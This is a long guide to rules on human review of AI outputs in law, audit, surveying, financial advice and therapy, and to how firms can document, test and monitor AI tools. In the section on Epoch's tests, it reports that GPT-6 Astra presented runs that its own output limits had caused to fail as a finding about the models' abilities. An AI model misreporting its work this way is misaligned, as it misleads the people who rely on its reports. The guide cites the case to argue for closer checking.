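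The FRC's 2026 guidance on AI adds no requirements to these. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) explains that the guidance codifies good practice, does not respond to deficiencies found in audits, and leaves the human auditor as accountable as before. Auditors still use professional judgement to decide how much checking a tool needs, depending on the tool and its use. The FRC refers firms to the UK version of ISQM 1 for how AI fits into their quality management. A firm can depart from the guidance without breaking a rule, but if the contract tool then misses a return clause, the firm will have to defend its own method under the standards.

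### Surveyors and the material impact test

RICS has gone furthest in putting AI duties in writing. Its standard binds members and regulated firms worldwide. It distinguishes what they "must" do from what they "should" do, and accepts an equally good alternative only for the "should" items. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases, and Pullinger and Rowlands think judges are likely to do so too. If the standard conflicts with local legislation, the legislation prevails, but the surveyor must record the conflict and report it to RICS.

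The standard applies only to AI outputs with a "material impact" on the delivery of a surveying service. The test is whether the output can influence how the surveyor delivers the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has, given how she actually uses it. Typical cases are a summary she relies on in writing a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation on which part of a building to check for a fault.

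A surveyor reporting on the condition of a Victorian house might give an AI tool forty pages of old damp reports and repair records, then work from its one-page summary. The standard covers that summary because it can substantially influence her service. She uses it to decide where to look and what to write, so if it omits a failed repair to the chimney, her report may omit the repair too.

Her firm also uses AI to book inspections. This affects when she visits, but not what she examines or concludes, so the booking is probably outside the standard, which recognises that some outputs are incidental to surveying. That could change if the software also set the length of each visit based on the house's predicted condition, because a surveyor given thirty minutes for a house predicted to be sound might not inspect the loft.

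If the firm decides that its use of AI will have a material impact, it must record that decision and the reasons. The standard does not require a record if the firm decides the impact will not be material. A RICS summary is slightly broader and includes systems with the "potential" for material impact. A sentence about the booking software in the firm's file would satisfy both versions.

Where the RICS standard applies, individual members must learn how AI systems work and fail, while firms are responsible for policies, registers and enquiries to suppliers. Both must ensure that someone assesses in writing whether an output is reliable. Clients must be told in writing, before the work starts, when and for what purpose the surveyor will use AI. The terms of engagement must also explain how a client can opt out, if that is possible. Lawyers in New York, by contrast, can use AI in a court filing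 without telling the court.

### Financial advice and therapy

Under EU rules, a firm must assess whether an investment suits the client before recommending it. The 2016 delegated regulation under MiFID II, the EU's main investment services law, provides that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for that assessment. The regulation does not require a human adviser to approve each recommendation. The firm must give retail clients a written statement of why the advice is suitable, which explains the advice but not how anyone reviewed the software.

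The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Under those rules, whether written material needs approval depends mainly on its audience. A qualified supervisor must generally approve it before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An AI-drafted newsletter therefore needs approval, whereas an AI-drafted email to one client usually needs only the firm's ordinary supervision of correspondence.

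Illinois regulates AI in therapy by statute. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for supporting work such as keeping notes, as long as they take full responsibility for it. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing. AI may produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if the licensed professional reviews and approves them.

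Some uses of AI are unlawful even with human review. A therapist in Illinois may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. A therapist who read every message from a therapy chatbot before it reached the client would still have to show that the chatbot was not communicating with the client, which would be hard. None of the other professions' rules described here bans a use of AI so directly.

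### Who reviews, how much, and with what record

| Profession | Who must review | Must someone review every output? | Is a written record compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who uses or relies on the output | Legal research, yes, in England. Under ABA Opinion 512 it depends on the tool and the task | Not generally, though some courts require a certificate or a note of the check |
| Audit | The audit team, with the engagement partner reviewing significant matters and judgements | No | Yes, of what audit work was reviewed, by whom and when |
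| Surveying | A named, qualified surveyor, or someone she supervises | Each material output, but random samples are enough for high volumes | Yes |
| Financial advice | In the EU, the firm decides. In the US, a qualified supervisor for material sent to many retail investors | No | Yes for the advice itself in the EU, but not for a review of the AI |
| Therapy in Illinois | The licensed professional | Every treatment plan and therapeutic recommendation | The Act sets no separate record of the review |

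The audit entry on records comes from another auditing standard, ISA 230, which applies whether a person or a tool prepared the work. It predates AI, so auditors were recording who had reviewed what long before anyone asked them to prove human control of software. Most lawyers advising clients have no equivalent rule. The associate can open every case cited in the lease memo, as *Ayinde* requires, and have no record of doing so a year later.

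### Detailed rules or existing duties

The best argument for detailed rules is that general duties have not been enough. Every lawyer who cited an invented case in a court filing was already under a duty not to mislead the court. With a specific rule, a busy practitioner knows what to do and can less easily plead ignorance. Specific rules may matter most in small practices, which have no quality department to work out what "competence" means for a new tool. The large audit firms, by contrast, have specialists who can turn the FRC's broad guidance into procedures. Pullinger and Rowlands acknowledge that surveyors' knowledge of AI is uneven, which is another reason to spell out a minimum.

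Critics answer that the detailed rules are hard to write and add work without adding protection. The US federal judiciary's attempts to make rules for AI are stuck on the burden for litigators, the speed of the technology and the definition of AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Similarly, Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that, under the English proposals, even routine preparation and research might count as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence. The certificate may also add little protection, because a lawyer who does not check her citations may not check the certificate either.

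Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks court cases involving invented citations, found that they had become less common worldwide in 2026. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. If better models account for most of the fall, lawyers may not be checking any more carefully than before, and the remaining errors will be rarer and easier to miss.

A detailed rule seems most useful when it specifies the check and least useful when it depends on whether someone used AI. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI tools for her research, but later told the court that she might have unknowingly relied on AI-generated summaries in ordinary web searches. The court had no evidence that the fake cases came from those summaries, but plenty of lawyers could use AI without realising it. Such a lawyer won't think a certificate for AI-assisted filings applies to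 her, whereas a rule that she must look up every case she cites would apply whether or not she used AI.

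## Deciding where a person must act, and writing it down

Most professional rules let the firm decide how closely someone must check each use of AI. A firm can decide this in six steps: list its AI systems, split each one into uses, record which uses affect client work, choose a level of human control for each use, name the people responsible and set a date to reconsider. RICS requires surveyors to take several of these steps, so a surveying firm is a convenient example, but the same steps would work for a law firm or an auditor.

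### From systems to uses

Listing the systems is hard because AI often comes inside other software. A surveying firm may know that it pays for a general AI assistant but not that its booking program gained an AI feature in the last update. Loring and Baptista (2026), in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, point out that a rule requiring extra review of high-risk AI works only for the systems a firm manages to identify. The firm can start with its software invoices, but it should also ask staff what they use, including on free accounts.

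One system can have uses that need very different checks. Surveyors might use an AI assistant to summarise old repair records, find rent review dates in leases and write posts for the firm's website. A mistake in a post is embarrassing, but a missed rent review can cost a landlord years of higher rent. The FRC assumes that an audit firm will certify, or formally approve, a tool for one use case at a time, and lets the firm decide how broad a use case is. Broad definitions mean fewer approvals but more work on each. "Summarising documents" is probably too broad, because an omitted paragraph matters more in a lease than in a trade magazine.

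The firm then records whether each use has a material impact on its service, meaning broadly that the output can influence how the surveyor does the work. If so, Pullinger and Rowlands require a written assessment, before the firm starts using the system, of whether AI is the most appropriate tool. The firm must consider:

- its services, the task and the other tools available
- any information it can get on the tools' environmental impact and their effect on stakeholders
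- data risks
- the risk of errors and bias, and what would follow from them.

A firm doesn't have to write a new statement for every job. A standing statement is enough if it explicitly lists the firm's services, the purpose of the AI in each, and the reasons for choosing it.

### The registers and the policy

The AI register must list each system with a material impact, what the firm uses it for, the date of first use and the date when the firm will next review whether it suits the task. It doesn't have to show who checks the output or how, but a firm that adds a column for each can see which uses nobody checks.

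The risk register takes more work. It must cover at least four risks: bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and the system's retention or use of data that the firm enters. For each risk, the firm must record:

- a description
- how likely it is and how much harm it would do
- the plan for managing it
- the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much of this risk it will accept
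- regular updates on progress
- a red, amber or green rating, or something similar.

The staff who make decisions about the firm's use of AI must review and update the risk register at least every quarter.

A useful entry is specific enough to act on, unlike "AI may make mistakes (medium)". Under "wrong outputs", the firm might write that a summary of repair records may leave out a past repair, that this happened in 4 of 100 tests, and that a surveyor who relied on the summary might not look for a recurring defect. The firm might plan for the surveyor to read the records herself. It might describe its risk appetite as "cautious", the middle of five categories that Pullinger and Rowlands list, and rate the risk amber.

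The firm also needs a policy on responsible use, which can be a separate document or part of an existing one, such as its IT policy. The policy must set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone who buys or uses AI, require relevant training at least once a year, and help staff identify and reduce risks. It must also state how human control and judgement interact with the firm's AI systems. This applies to systems the firm built and those it bought, even if the supplier has its own controls. Pullinger and Rowlands mention regular monitoring and dip samples as possible forms of human control, but leave the firm to decide which form suits each use.

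### Five levels of control

In practice, a firm can choose between five levels:

- Full check: someone compares every output with the material behind it, or does enough of the work again to form an independent view.
- Check of cited passages: someone opens each passage the system cites and confirms that it supports the output, but does not read the rest.
- Dip sample: someone checks a random selection of outputs at regular intervals.
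- Control points only: a person acts at an AI agent's control points, and nobody routinely checks anything else.
- No routine check: the firm looks into an output only if someone complains or notices a fault.

Where a person must act depends on how much harm an error could do, whether the firm could undo it, how reliable the tool was in tests, and whether a reviewer could spot the error.

A rough calculation can help a firm decide whether to check every summary. Suppose that a check takes £10 of a surveyor's time, that 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and that the surveyor notices two in three of those errors. The firm then spends £750 for each error it catches (£10 ÷ (0.02 × 2/3)). Checking every summary is worth the money if a serious error costs more than that on average. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the figure rises to £7,500, and a dip sample may be more sensible.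 The calculation is less useful if a single rare error could ruin a client, and irrelevant if a rule requires the check anyway, as with legal research in England.

The error rate used in the calculation has to come from tests that resemble real use. The FRC notes that central testing may give a firm less confidence in a tool when staff write their own prompts, because those prompts can change how the tool behaves. More extensive review may then be appropriate.

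A firm can rely on a dip sample where errors are easy to undo, because it can correct earlier outputs when it discovers a pattern. A surveyor can move a misfiled photograph in seconds, but she may be unable to rescue a rent review once the deadline for serving notice has passed. Shepherdson (2026), in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, would have a person review high-risk outputs before they affect anyone, but accept later monitoring for some lower-risk ones. His high-risk group includes all legal and financial work, which is too broad a category for a law or accountancy firm because it would cover nearly everything the firm does.

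The choice between a full check and a check of cited passages often depends on how visible an error would be. Suppose a tool gives the rent review date in a lease and cites the clause. A surveyor who opens the clause will see if the tool misread the date, but she won't see that a later deed changed it if the tool never cited the deed. Checking citations therefore works well for finding invented or distorted material but poorly for finding omissions. If even a full check is unlikely to reveal an error, more reviewing won't help much. The FRC lists this as a reason for firms to set stricter rules on when and how staff use the tool.

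A surveying firm might end up with these decisions:

| Use | Material impact? | Level of control | Main reason | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising repair records before a house survey | Yes | Full check | The summary gives no sign of what it omits | The surveyor on the job |
| Finding rent review dates in leases | Yes | Check of cited clauses, plus a separate search for later deeds | A missed date is expensive and may be final | The surveyor advising on the lease |
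| Sorting thousands of inspection photographs by room | Yes | Dip sample | Errors are cheap and easy to correct | The head of building surveys |
| Chasing the firm's unpaid invoices with an AI agent | No | Control point before any threat of legal action | Ordinary reminders do little harm | The finance manager |
| Booking inspections | No | No routine check | Clients and surveyors soon notice a wrong time | The office manager |

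The surveyor changes from house to house, so the register can list the role, with the surveyor's name in the job file. RICS requires a written reliability decision or dip samples for material outputs, so a surveying firm can use the two lightest levels on their own only for outputs with no material impact.

### Board minutes and sales contracts

The FRC uses two tools at an imaginary audit firm as examples. An auditor reads everything that one tool processes, but nobody reviews the other tool's individual classifications.

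Auditors read a company's board minutes to understand the company and look for signs of risk. The firm's tool summarises the minutes and points to the parts most likely to matter. It divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across meetings and combines the results. Specialists wrote the prompts, which tell the model to cite a passage for everything it includes and to include a matter if in doubt. The firm has tested the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors. The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She must look more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of risk.

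Although the auditor still reads the minutes, the summary helps her concentrate on the most relevant parts and may show her something she would have missed. The firm recognised that a more complex system might, in theory, make the reading unnecessary, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough. It judged that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence in the summary. Because she reads them, the firm can also approve a tool that makes more mistakes than it could otherwise accept.

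Auditors often test a sample of a company's contracts when they audit revenue, and the other tool chooses that sample. A language model extracts terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue. Some are simple, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract, while others require judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods over time. The software uses these indicators to score each contract and adds every contract above a threshold to the sample. The auditor tests those contracts and can see which indicators each one had.

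The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits her understanding of the company, but nobody reviews each contract's score. She also decides the questions that the tool refers to her when the model's output is uncertain.

Both arrangements are defensible because the auditor uses the outputs differently. She relies on the summary to understand the company, and she could not tell from the summary alone that it had left out a lawsuit. A contract's score only determines whether she tests that contract. If the tool selects a harmless one, she loses some time. If it misses a risky one, that contract goes untested, but so do most contracts under any sampling method, and she may have other evidence about the same revenue. The summary is also quicker to check. Reading a year's minutes might take an afternoon, while checking every classification for a company with 2,000 contracts would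 take 1,000 hours at half an hour each. Testing a sample of 80 would take 40 hours.

The firm makes up for the missing review with more testing in advance. It tests each prompt separately, tries the tool on contracts from different sectors and includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the tool refers them to a person. It can also lower the threshold so more contracts go into the sample. In the FRC's view, a firm may tolerate more faulty outputs from a tool if the whole procedure still leaves less risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives.

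The contract tool's weakness is that it can give a risky contract a low score. The auditor tests only high-scoring contracts, so she has little direct evidence about the rest, although the firm trains her to watch for signs of trouble there. The referrals depend on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns that some tools produce confident-sounding answers even when they are wrong. A firm could reduce this weakness by also testing a small random sample of the low-scoring contracts.

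### How much checking current models need

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt, with no human help. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

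In November, Hong (2026) reported in Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, fell short, so a firm can't choose its level of checking from a model's benchmark scores.

To catch a mistake like the one GPT-6 Astra made in the October round, a reviewer needs to see the settings and the failed runs as well as the write-up. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

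Epoch's results are a good reason to keep a full check on open-ended work such as advice and opinions, although its tasks were not leases or audits and a professional would normally correct a model along the way. A score of 65% also does not mean that 35% of the statements were wrong. The models did better on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A firm can likewise relax its checks one narrow task at a time, after testing the tool on each.

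Models change so quickly that a review date two years away is too late. Six months would be more sensible, with an earlier review if the supplier changes the model or staff start using the tool for something new.

### Turning "human review" into a control

Many policies and contracts contain some version of "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review". Loring and Baptista, who practise at the law firm Jones Walker, accept that this sentence may be true, but it doesn't specify who the reviewer is, what she sees, how long she has or whether she can reject the output without penalty, so even a five-second glance at a summary would comply. They distinguish a stated control from the mechanism that makes it work and from the evidence that it worked, and the sentence provides only the first.

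Shepherdson gives a better example for recruitment. A trained HR professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, sees the source data and the reasons for the score, and can override the recommendation. The organisation logs approvals and overrides, and reviews the process monthly. The example still lacks a time allowance and a standard for deciding whether an output is good enough.

For the summaries of repair records, a full control statement might read:

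> This control applies whenever a surveyor uses the AI assistant to summarise a property's repair records. The surveyor named on the job must check the summary before she inspects the property. She receives the original records, the summary with page references, and a list of the errors the firm found in testing. She reads the records in full, for which the firm allows 40 minutes for up to 50 pages and more for longer files. She may accept the summary only if it includes every past repair to the roof, the structure and the damp-proofing, gives the correct date and result of each, and contains nothing that the records do not support. She needs no permission to correct it, reject it or work without it. She notes on the job file which pages she read, what errors she found and whether she accepted the summary. If a repair is missing, she tells the head of building surveys the same day. He can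 suspend this use of the assistant and must arrange a second check of the past month's summaries. Every quarter, he reviews the errors and changes the prompts, the training or this control if necessary.

The statement covers the eight elements that Loring and Baptista look for in a working control: what triggers it, who performs it, what information and authority that person has, when she acts, what evidence she leaves, what happens if she finds a problem, and how the firm learns from it. It also sets a time allowance and a standard, so a manager can tell whether a surveyor followed it.

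Loring and Baptista recommend running a real or typical case through the finished control to see where it depends on someone having enough time, information or support. The firm could start with the surveyor's diary. If she inspects nine houses a week, the checks will take her six hours. If she has only two hours free, the firm will have to give her fewer houses or stop using the summaries.

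## Documenting control over a system the firm builds

A firm builds an AI system when it decides how the system will work, even if another company trained the model inside it. A few firms train a model on their own data. Others fine-tune a bought model, which means training it further on selected examples. The most common approach is to leave a bought model unchanged and add the firm's own prompts, documents and workflow. For example, a surveying firm that wants to find rent review dates in leases might license a model, write instructions for it, add software that splits each lease into numbered clauses, and design a screen that shows surveyors the results.

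The FRC gives several reasons to be wary of fine-tuning. The supplier may not allow it for the latest models. It can make the model worse at tasks outside the new examples, and it can be expensive. It also weakens the firm's grounds for relying on the supplier's tests, because the firm has changed the model the supplier tested. Better prompts, or a tool that fetches relevant documents for the model, are often preferable.

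A prompt that one surveyor writes for herself hardly counts as a system. If the firm puts the prompt in a shared library and tells everyone to use it, a mistake in it will recur on every job, so the firm should keep at least a short file on it. If the system is on the AI Act's high-risk list, the firm may also have a provider's duties.

### Purpose and limits

The file should begin by stating what the tool is for and what it does not do. The surveying firm might write that its tool finds rent review dates in typed commercial leases but does not look for later deeds, work out the deadline for serving notice or read handwritten amendments.

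The exclusions matter because people can misuse a correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uses a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. She mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for other obligations.

Pullinger and Rowlands require surveyors who develop an AI system to record three things before general deployment: its application, its potential risks and benefits for a specific task, and other possible approaches to that task. Here, the other approach might be a trainee with a search box. Developers must also:

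- assess the system's sustainability impact in writing
- involve a diverse range of stakeholders and record everyone directly involved
- document that the development complies with data and confidentiality laws
- get written permission from individuals before using their personal data in development
- have policies and processes for assessing the quality of the data.

Firms can easily overlook the duty to get permission. Old leases often name individual tenants and guarantors, so a firm that uses these leases to develop its prompts should first remove the personal details or get those people's permission.

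It is unclear how far these duties apply to a firm that only builds software around a model it bought. The RICS standard describes development as work such as selecting training data and setting algorithms, which fits training a model much better than building software around one. Keeping the records anyway is safer than arguing later about whether the duties applied. But the records are not enough by themselves. The list for developers does not mention test results or who will review the output, so a firm could complete it without showing that its tool works.

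### Giving the reviewer something to check

If the tool shows only a date, such as 24 June 2028, the surveyor has to search the lease to check it. The firm can prevent this by having the software number the clauses and requiring the model to cite one for every date. The FRC expects citations to make invented answers less likely and easier to spot. Ordinary software can then reject an answer that cites a clause the lease does not contain or gives a review date before the lease began.

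Splitting the task into steps also helps. Many leases set reviews for every fifth anniversary of the start of the term instead of giving dates. The model can find that wording and the start date, and a calculator can work out the anniversaries. If the screen shows each step, the surveyor can see where a wrong date came from.

The prompt can also tell the model to flag any answer it is unsure of, but the firm needs to test whether the flags are reliable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes a check of whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. If the tool marks 100 dates as "90% sure", about 90 of them should be right. If only 70 are, the score will mislead surveyors and the firm should remove it.

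The stop function must let a surveyor reject the date for a single lease and enter her own, and let a manager switch the tool off for everyone. The design notes should explain what happens to unfinished work, because stopping the tool halfway through 300 leases could leave unchecked dates in the firm's diary. Buscemi and colleagues would confirm that a person can take control at any time, but they class all seven of their checks on human oversight as controls on procedures and design, not tests. The firm should use the stop function during testing and record what happened.

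### Testing the tool on 150 leases

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, says a test plan should set out the criteria, the number of cases and how the firm will choose them, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. The firm should write the plan before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on a tool can easily persuade itself that the accuracy it achieved was the target all along.

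The FRC suggests testing expected uses, edge cases, diverse cases and known weaknesses. The surveying firm might draw 150 leases at random from its recent work, then add 40 difficult ones, such as those with two review clauses or none. A surveyor should find the correct dates before she sees the tool's answers. The firm should report the two groups separately, since only the random sample can show how often the tool fails in ordinary work.

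Suppose the tool gets all 150 leases right. If it failed on 2% of leases, the chance of 150 successes in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. By that rule, 600 cases without a failure would bring the limit down to 0.5%, and 3,000 would bring it down to 0.1%. A single failure among the 150 would raise the limit to just over 3%.

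From this result, the firm can write that the tested version of the tool probably fails on fewer than 2% of leases like those in the sample. The result does not show that the tool is 100% accurate. It also does not show that the tool is 98% accurate, because 2% is an upper limit and the true failure rate may be much lower.

The limit is also much higher for any type of lease that was rare in the sample. If only ten of the 150 were farm leases, the tool could fail on up to 26% of farm leases. The shortcut would give 30%, because it is less exact for small samples. Even for ordinary leases, a 2% failure rate would mean 20 wrong dates in every 1,000, so this result alone does not justify ending the checks.

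The calculation is valid only if the firm hasn't used the leases to develop the tool. If the firm finds three failures, rewrites the prompt to fix them and runs the same 150 leases again, a perfect score shows little more than that the firm fixed those three failures. The firm needs a fresh sample for the final test.

### Running each lease more than once

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A tool that misreads a particular lease one time in three will probably read it correctly on a single test run, but it has only a 13% chance of doing so five times in a row.

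In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and about 94% to 97.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

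Much of that last drop occurs because 16 answers give a model 16 chances to make a mistake. But across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others, so its score on a single run would have depended on luck. The variants also mattered, because when one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions.

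These percentages do not predict how a lease tool will perform, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. Their method is still worth copying. The surveying firm could run each lease five times, add versions with different names or reordered clauses, and fail any lease on which the tool makes even one mistake. The extra runs show whether the tool is consistent on those 150 leases, but they do not count as new leases, so the 2% limit does not change.

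### Deciding whether the tool is good enough

Whether a 2% limit is acceptable depends on what else protects the client. The FRC describes four kinds of mitigation for the risk of a bad output:

- system design and development, such as the clause numbers and the calculator
- certification, in which the firm examines the tool's inputs and design and tests its outputs
- staff education and governance, meaning training and rules on when and how to use the tool
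- human review and oversight.

A firm that is weak in one of these areas has to make up for it in another. A firm usually cannot inspect the data behind a bought model, so it may need to test more. If surveyors write their own prompts, the firm can limit them to tested prompts instead of adding review. If the tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough.

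Suppose the tool does fail on 2% of leases and surveyors notice two in three of the errors. Out of 1,000 leases, the tool gets 20 wrong and about 7 of those errors reach clients. To do as well without the surveyors, the tool would have to fail on no more than about 0.7% of leases, and the firm would need around 450 cases without a failure to show it. Testing another 300 leases might cost less than checking 1,000 every year. (The two-in-three figure is an assumption until the firm measures its own reviewers.)

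A stronger protection can replace another only if it catches the same errors, so even 10,000 successful tests would not replace the separate search for later deeds.

The person who approves the tool should not be the person who built it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. The approval should name the use, the model version, the permitted types of lease, the known faults and the checks the decision relies on. If the approver accepted a 2% limit because a surveyor would open every cited clause, that check should be a condition of using the tool.

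### Release, monitoring and testing again

A firm can release a tool to a few teams before it is fully certified. The FRC notes that these teams often also carry out the usual procedure in full. Two teams of surveyors might use the lease tool for a month while still finding every date by hand. The comparison takes extra time, but it shows how well the tool works on real leases and how colleagues who did not build it use it.

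After full release, the firm should monitor the quality of the outputs, patterns of failure and anything unexpected. The ICO recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reason. If ten corrections in a month all involve leases with two review clauses, the tool probably has a fault the firm can fix. A month with no corrections is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the surveyors may have stopped checking the outputs.

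The FRC lists five reasons to certify a tool again:

- a change to a component or input that materially alters performance
- a materially different use
- performance problems
- relevant changes to standards, regulatory guidance or internal policies
- the passage of time.

The firm has to test a new model version to know whether it materially alters performance. It should therefore keep a set of leases with known answers, and control when updates reach the tool so that it can test each new version on those leases first. If the new version does worse, the firm can stay on the old one while it investigates, as long as the supplier still offers it.

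### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 add

NIST's framework goes further on human oversight than the RICS list does. Under the framework, an organisation should document the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. It should also define, assess and document its oversight processes, and its policies should set out people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. Assessing these processes is the demanding part, because describing them is not enough. The framework is not a checklist, and NIST is revising it.

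ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It became a European standard, with its text unchanged, in March 2026. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the standard requires a documented AI policy and the operational controls that the organisation selects. None of the control titles listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) mentions human oversight. NIST's comparison matches its item on oversight processes to ISO controls on design processes, technical documentation and information for users. A firm that follows the ISO standard therefore has to decide where to describe its reviewers.

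| Part of the file | RICS list for developers | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Application, risks, benefits and other approaches | Intended purpose and limits of the system's knowledge | Requirements and specification; intended use |
| Human oversight | Not listed, though the firm's AI policy must cover it | Oversight processes and people's roles | Roles and responsibilities; responsible use |
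| Tests | Not listed | Test sets, measures and tools, and how far the results apply to other conditions | Verification and validation |
| Release | Records must exist before general deployment | A decision on whether to proceed | Deployment |
| Monitoring | Not listed, though the AI register needs a review date | A monitoring plan, including override, and who can switch the system off | Operation and monitoring; event logs |

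An outside body can certify that a firm's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. This is different from the firm's own certification of a tool. According to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), conformity with the standard does not establish that a deployed system is safe. A client who sees the certificate should still ask for the lease tool's test results.

More specific standards are in development. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was still a draft in November 2025, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a part on human oversight for their *AI trustworthiness framework*.

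### How the files go wrong

Tests are often too easy because the people who build a tool also choose the cases. They reuse the clean, typed leases they had when writing the prompts, perhaps all based on the firm's own template. The file then shows 150 successes but not that every lease had its review clause in the same place. A reader can spot the problem only if the file includes where the leases came from.

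Another common gap is a missing record of the model version. Suppose a landlord complains in June about a date that the tool found in March, and the supplier updated the model in April. If the file records only that the firm tested "the AI model" in January, nobody can tell whether the tests covered the version that made the mistake, or rerun that version. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a classification of gaps in AI Act compliance, lists logs that do not link to version information as one such gap. The firm can avoid this by recording the version, prompt and settings with each test result and each output.

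The most serious fault is a design that relies on a review nobody carries out. In the design notes, a surveyor checks each cited clause, but the tool sends its dates straight to the firm's diary and nobody is assigned to check the clauses. The approver accepted 20 wrong dates in 1,000 from the tool, expecting surveyors to reduce them to about 7, but all 20 now reach clients.

Designers can easily make this mistake because they tend to take the reviewer for granted. The EDPS (2025) says it is wrong to assume that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. Gaube and colleagues propose a documentation template with entries for the people who oversee the system, their tools and their working arrangements, including the time available for review.

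Before full release, a manager could pick ten dates from the trial and ask the surveyor responsible for each to show the clause she opened to check it. If several surveyors can't, the firm should give them time to do the check or withdraw the approval that depended on it.

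## Documenting control over a system the firm buys

A firm that buys an AI system is responsible for outputs it cannot fully trace. A surveying firm that licenses a document-review tool usually can't examine the data behind the model or follow its internal calculations, and the supplier may replace the model suddenly. The supplier may know little more, because it often licenses the model from another company. If the tool misses a warning about asbestos, the client will still complain to the surveyor who signed the report.

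The firm therefore has to work from indirect evidence. It can question the supplier, assess the answers, try the tool on its own work, negotiate terms, decide whether to approve the tool, and watch for changes afterwards. It should keep a dated record of each step, partly because clients may want to see it. Pullinger and Rowlands require firms to give clients, on request, written information about the checks they made before using a system.

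### Questions for the supplier

RICS requires detailed due diligence before a firm buys any AI system that will have a material impact on its surveying services. The firm must ask the supplier in writing for at least six things:

- the system's environmental impact
- the stakeholders involved in its development
- its compliance with data and confidentiality laws
- the permissions obtained for any data and content relating to individuals
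- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability.

The firm must follow up in writing where necessary, record what it learns and use it to decide whether to buy. If the supplier provides little or no information, the firm can still buy the system, but it must identify the risks this creates, enter them in its risk register and manage them.

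This rule is realistic because a supplier that rents its model probably can't fully describe the training data. Its weakness is that a firm can write "supplier did not respond", mark the entry amber and carry on. The entry is useful only if it names something that could go wrong on a job.

Vague answers also need a follow-up. If a supplier says only that it complies with all applicable laws, the firm still doesn't know where the supplier stores documents, how long it keeps them, or whether it trains models on them. A claim of 98% accuracy means little unless the firm knows how many documents were tested, what type they were, and what counted as an error. If the supplier offers an audit report or a certificate, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise the buyer to look for gaps relevant to its own use. For example, a security audit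 may not cover the accuracy of the tool's summaries.

### What a reviewer needs from the tool

A supplier could answer all six RICS questions and still sell a tool that nobody can review properly, because none of the questions directly covers how the tool fails in use, what it logs or when it changes.

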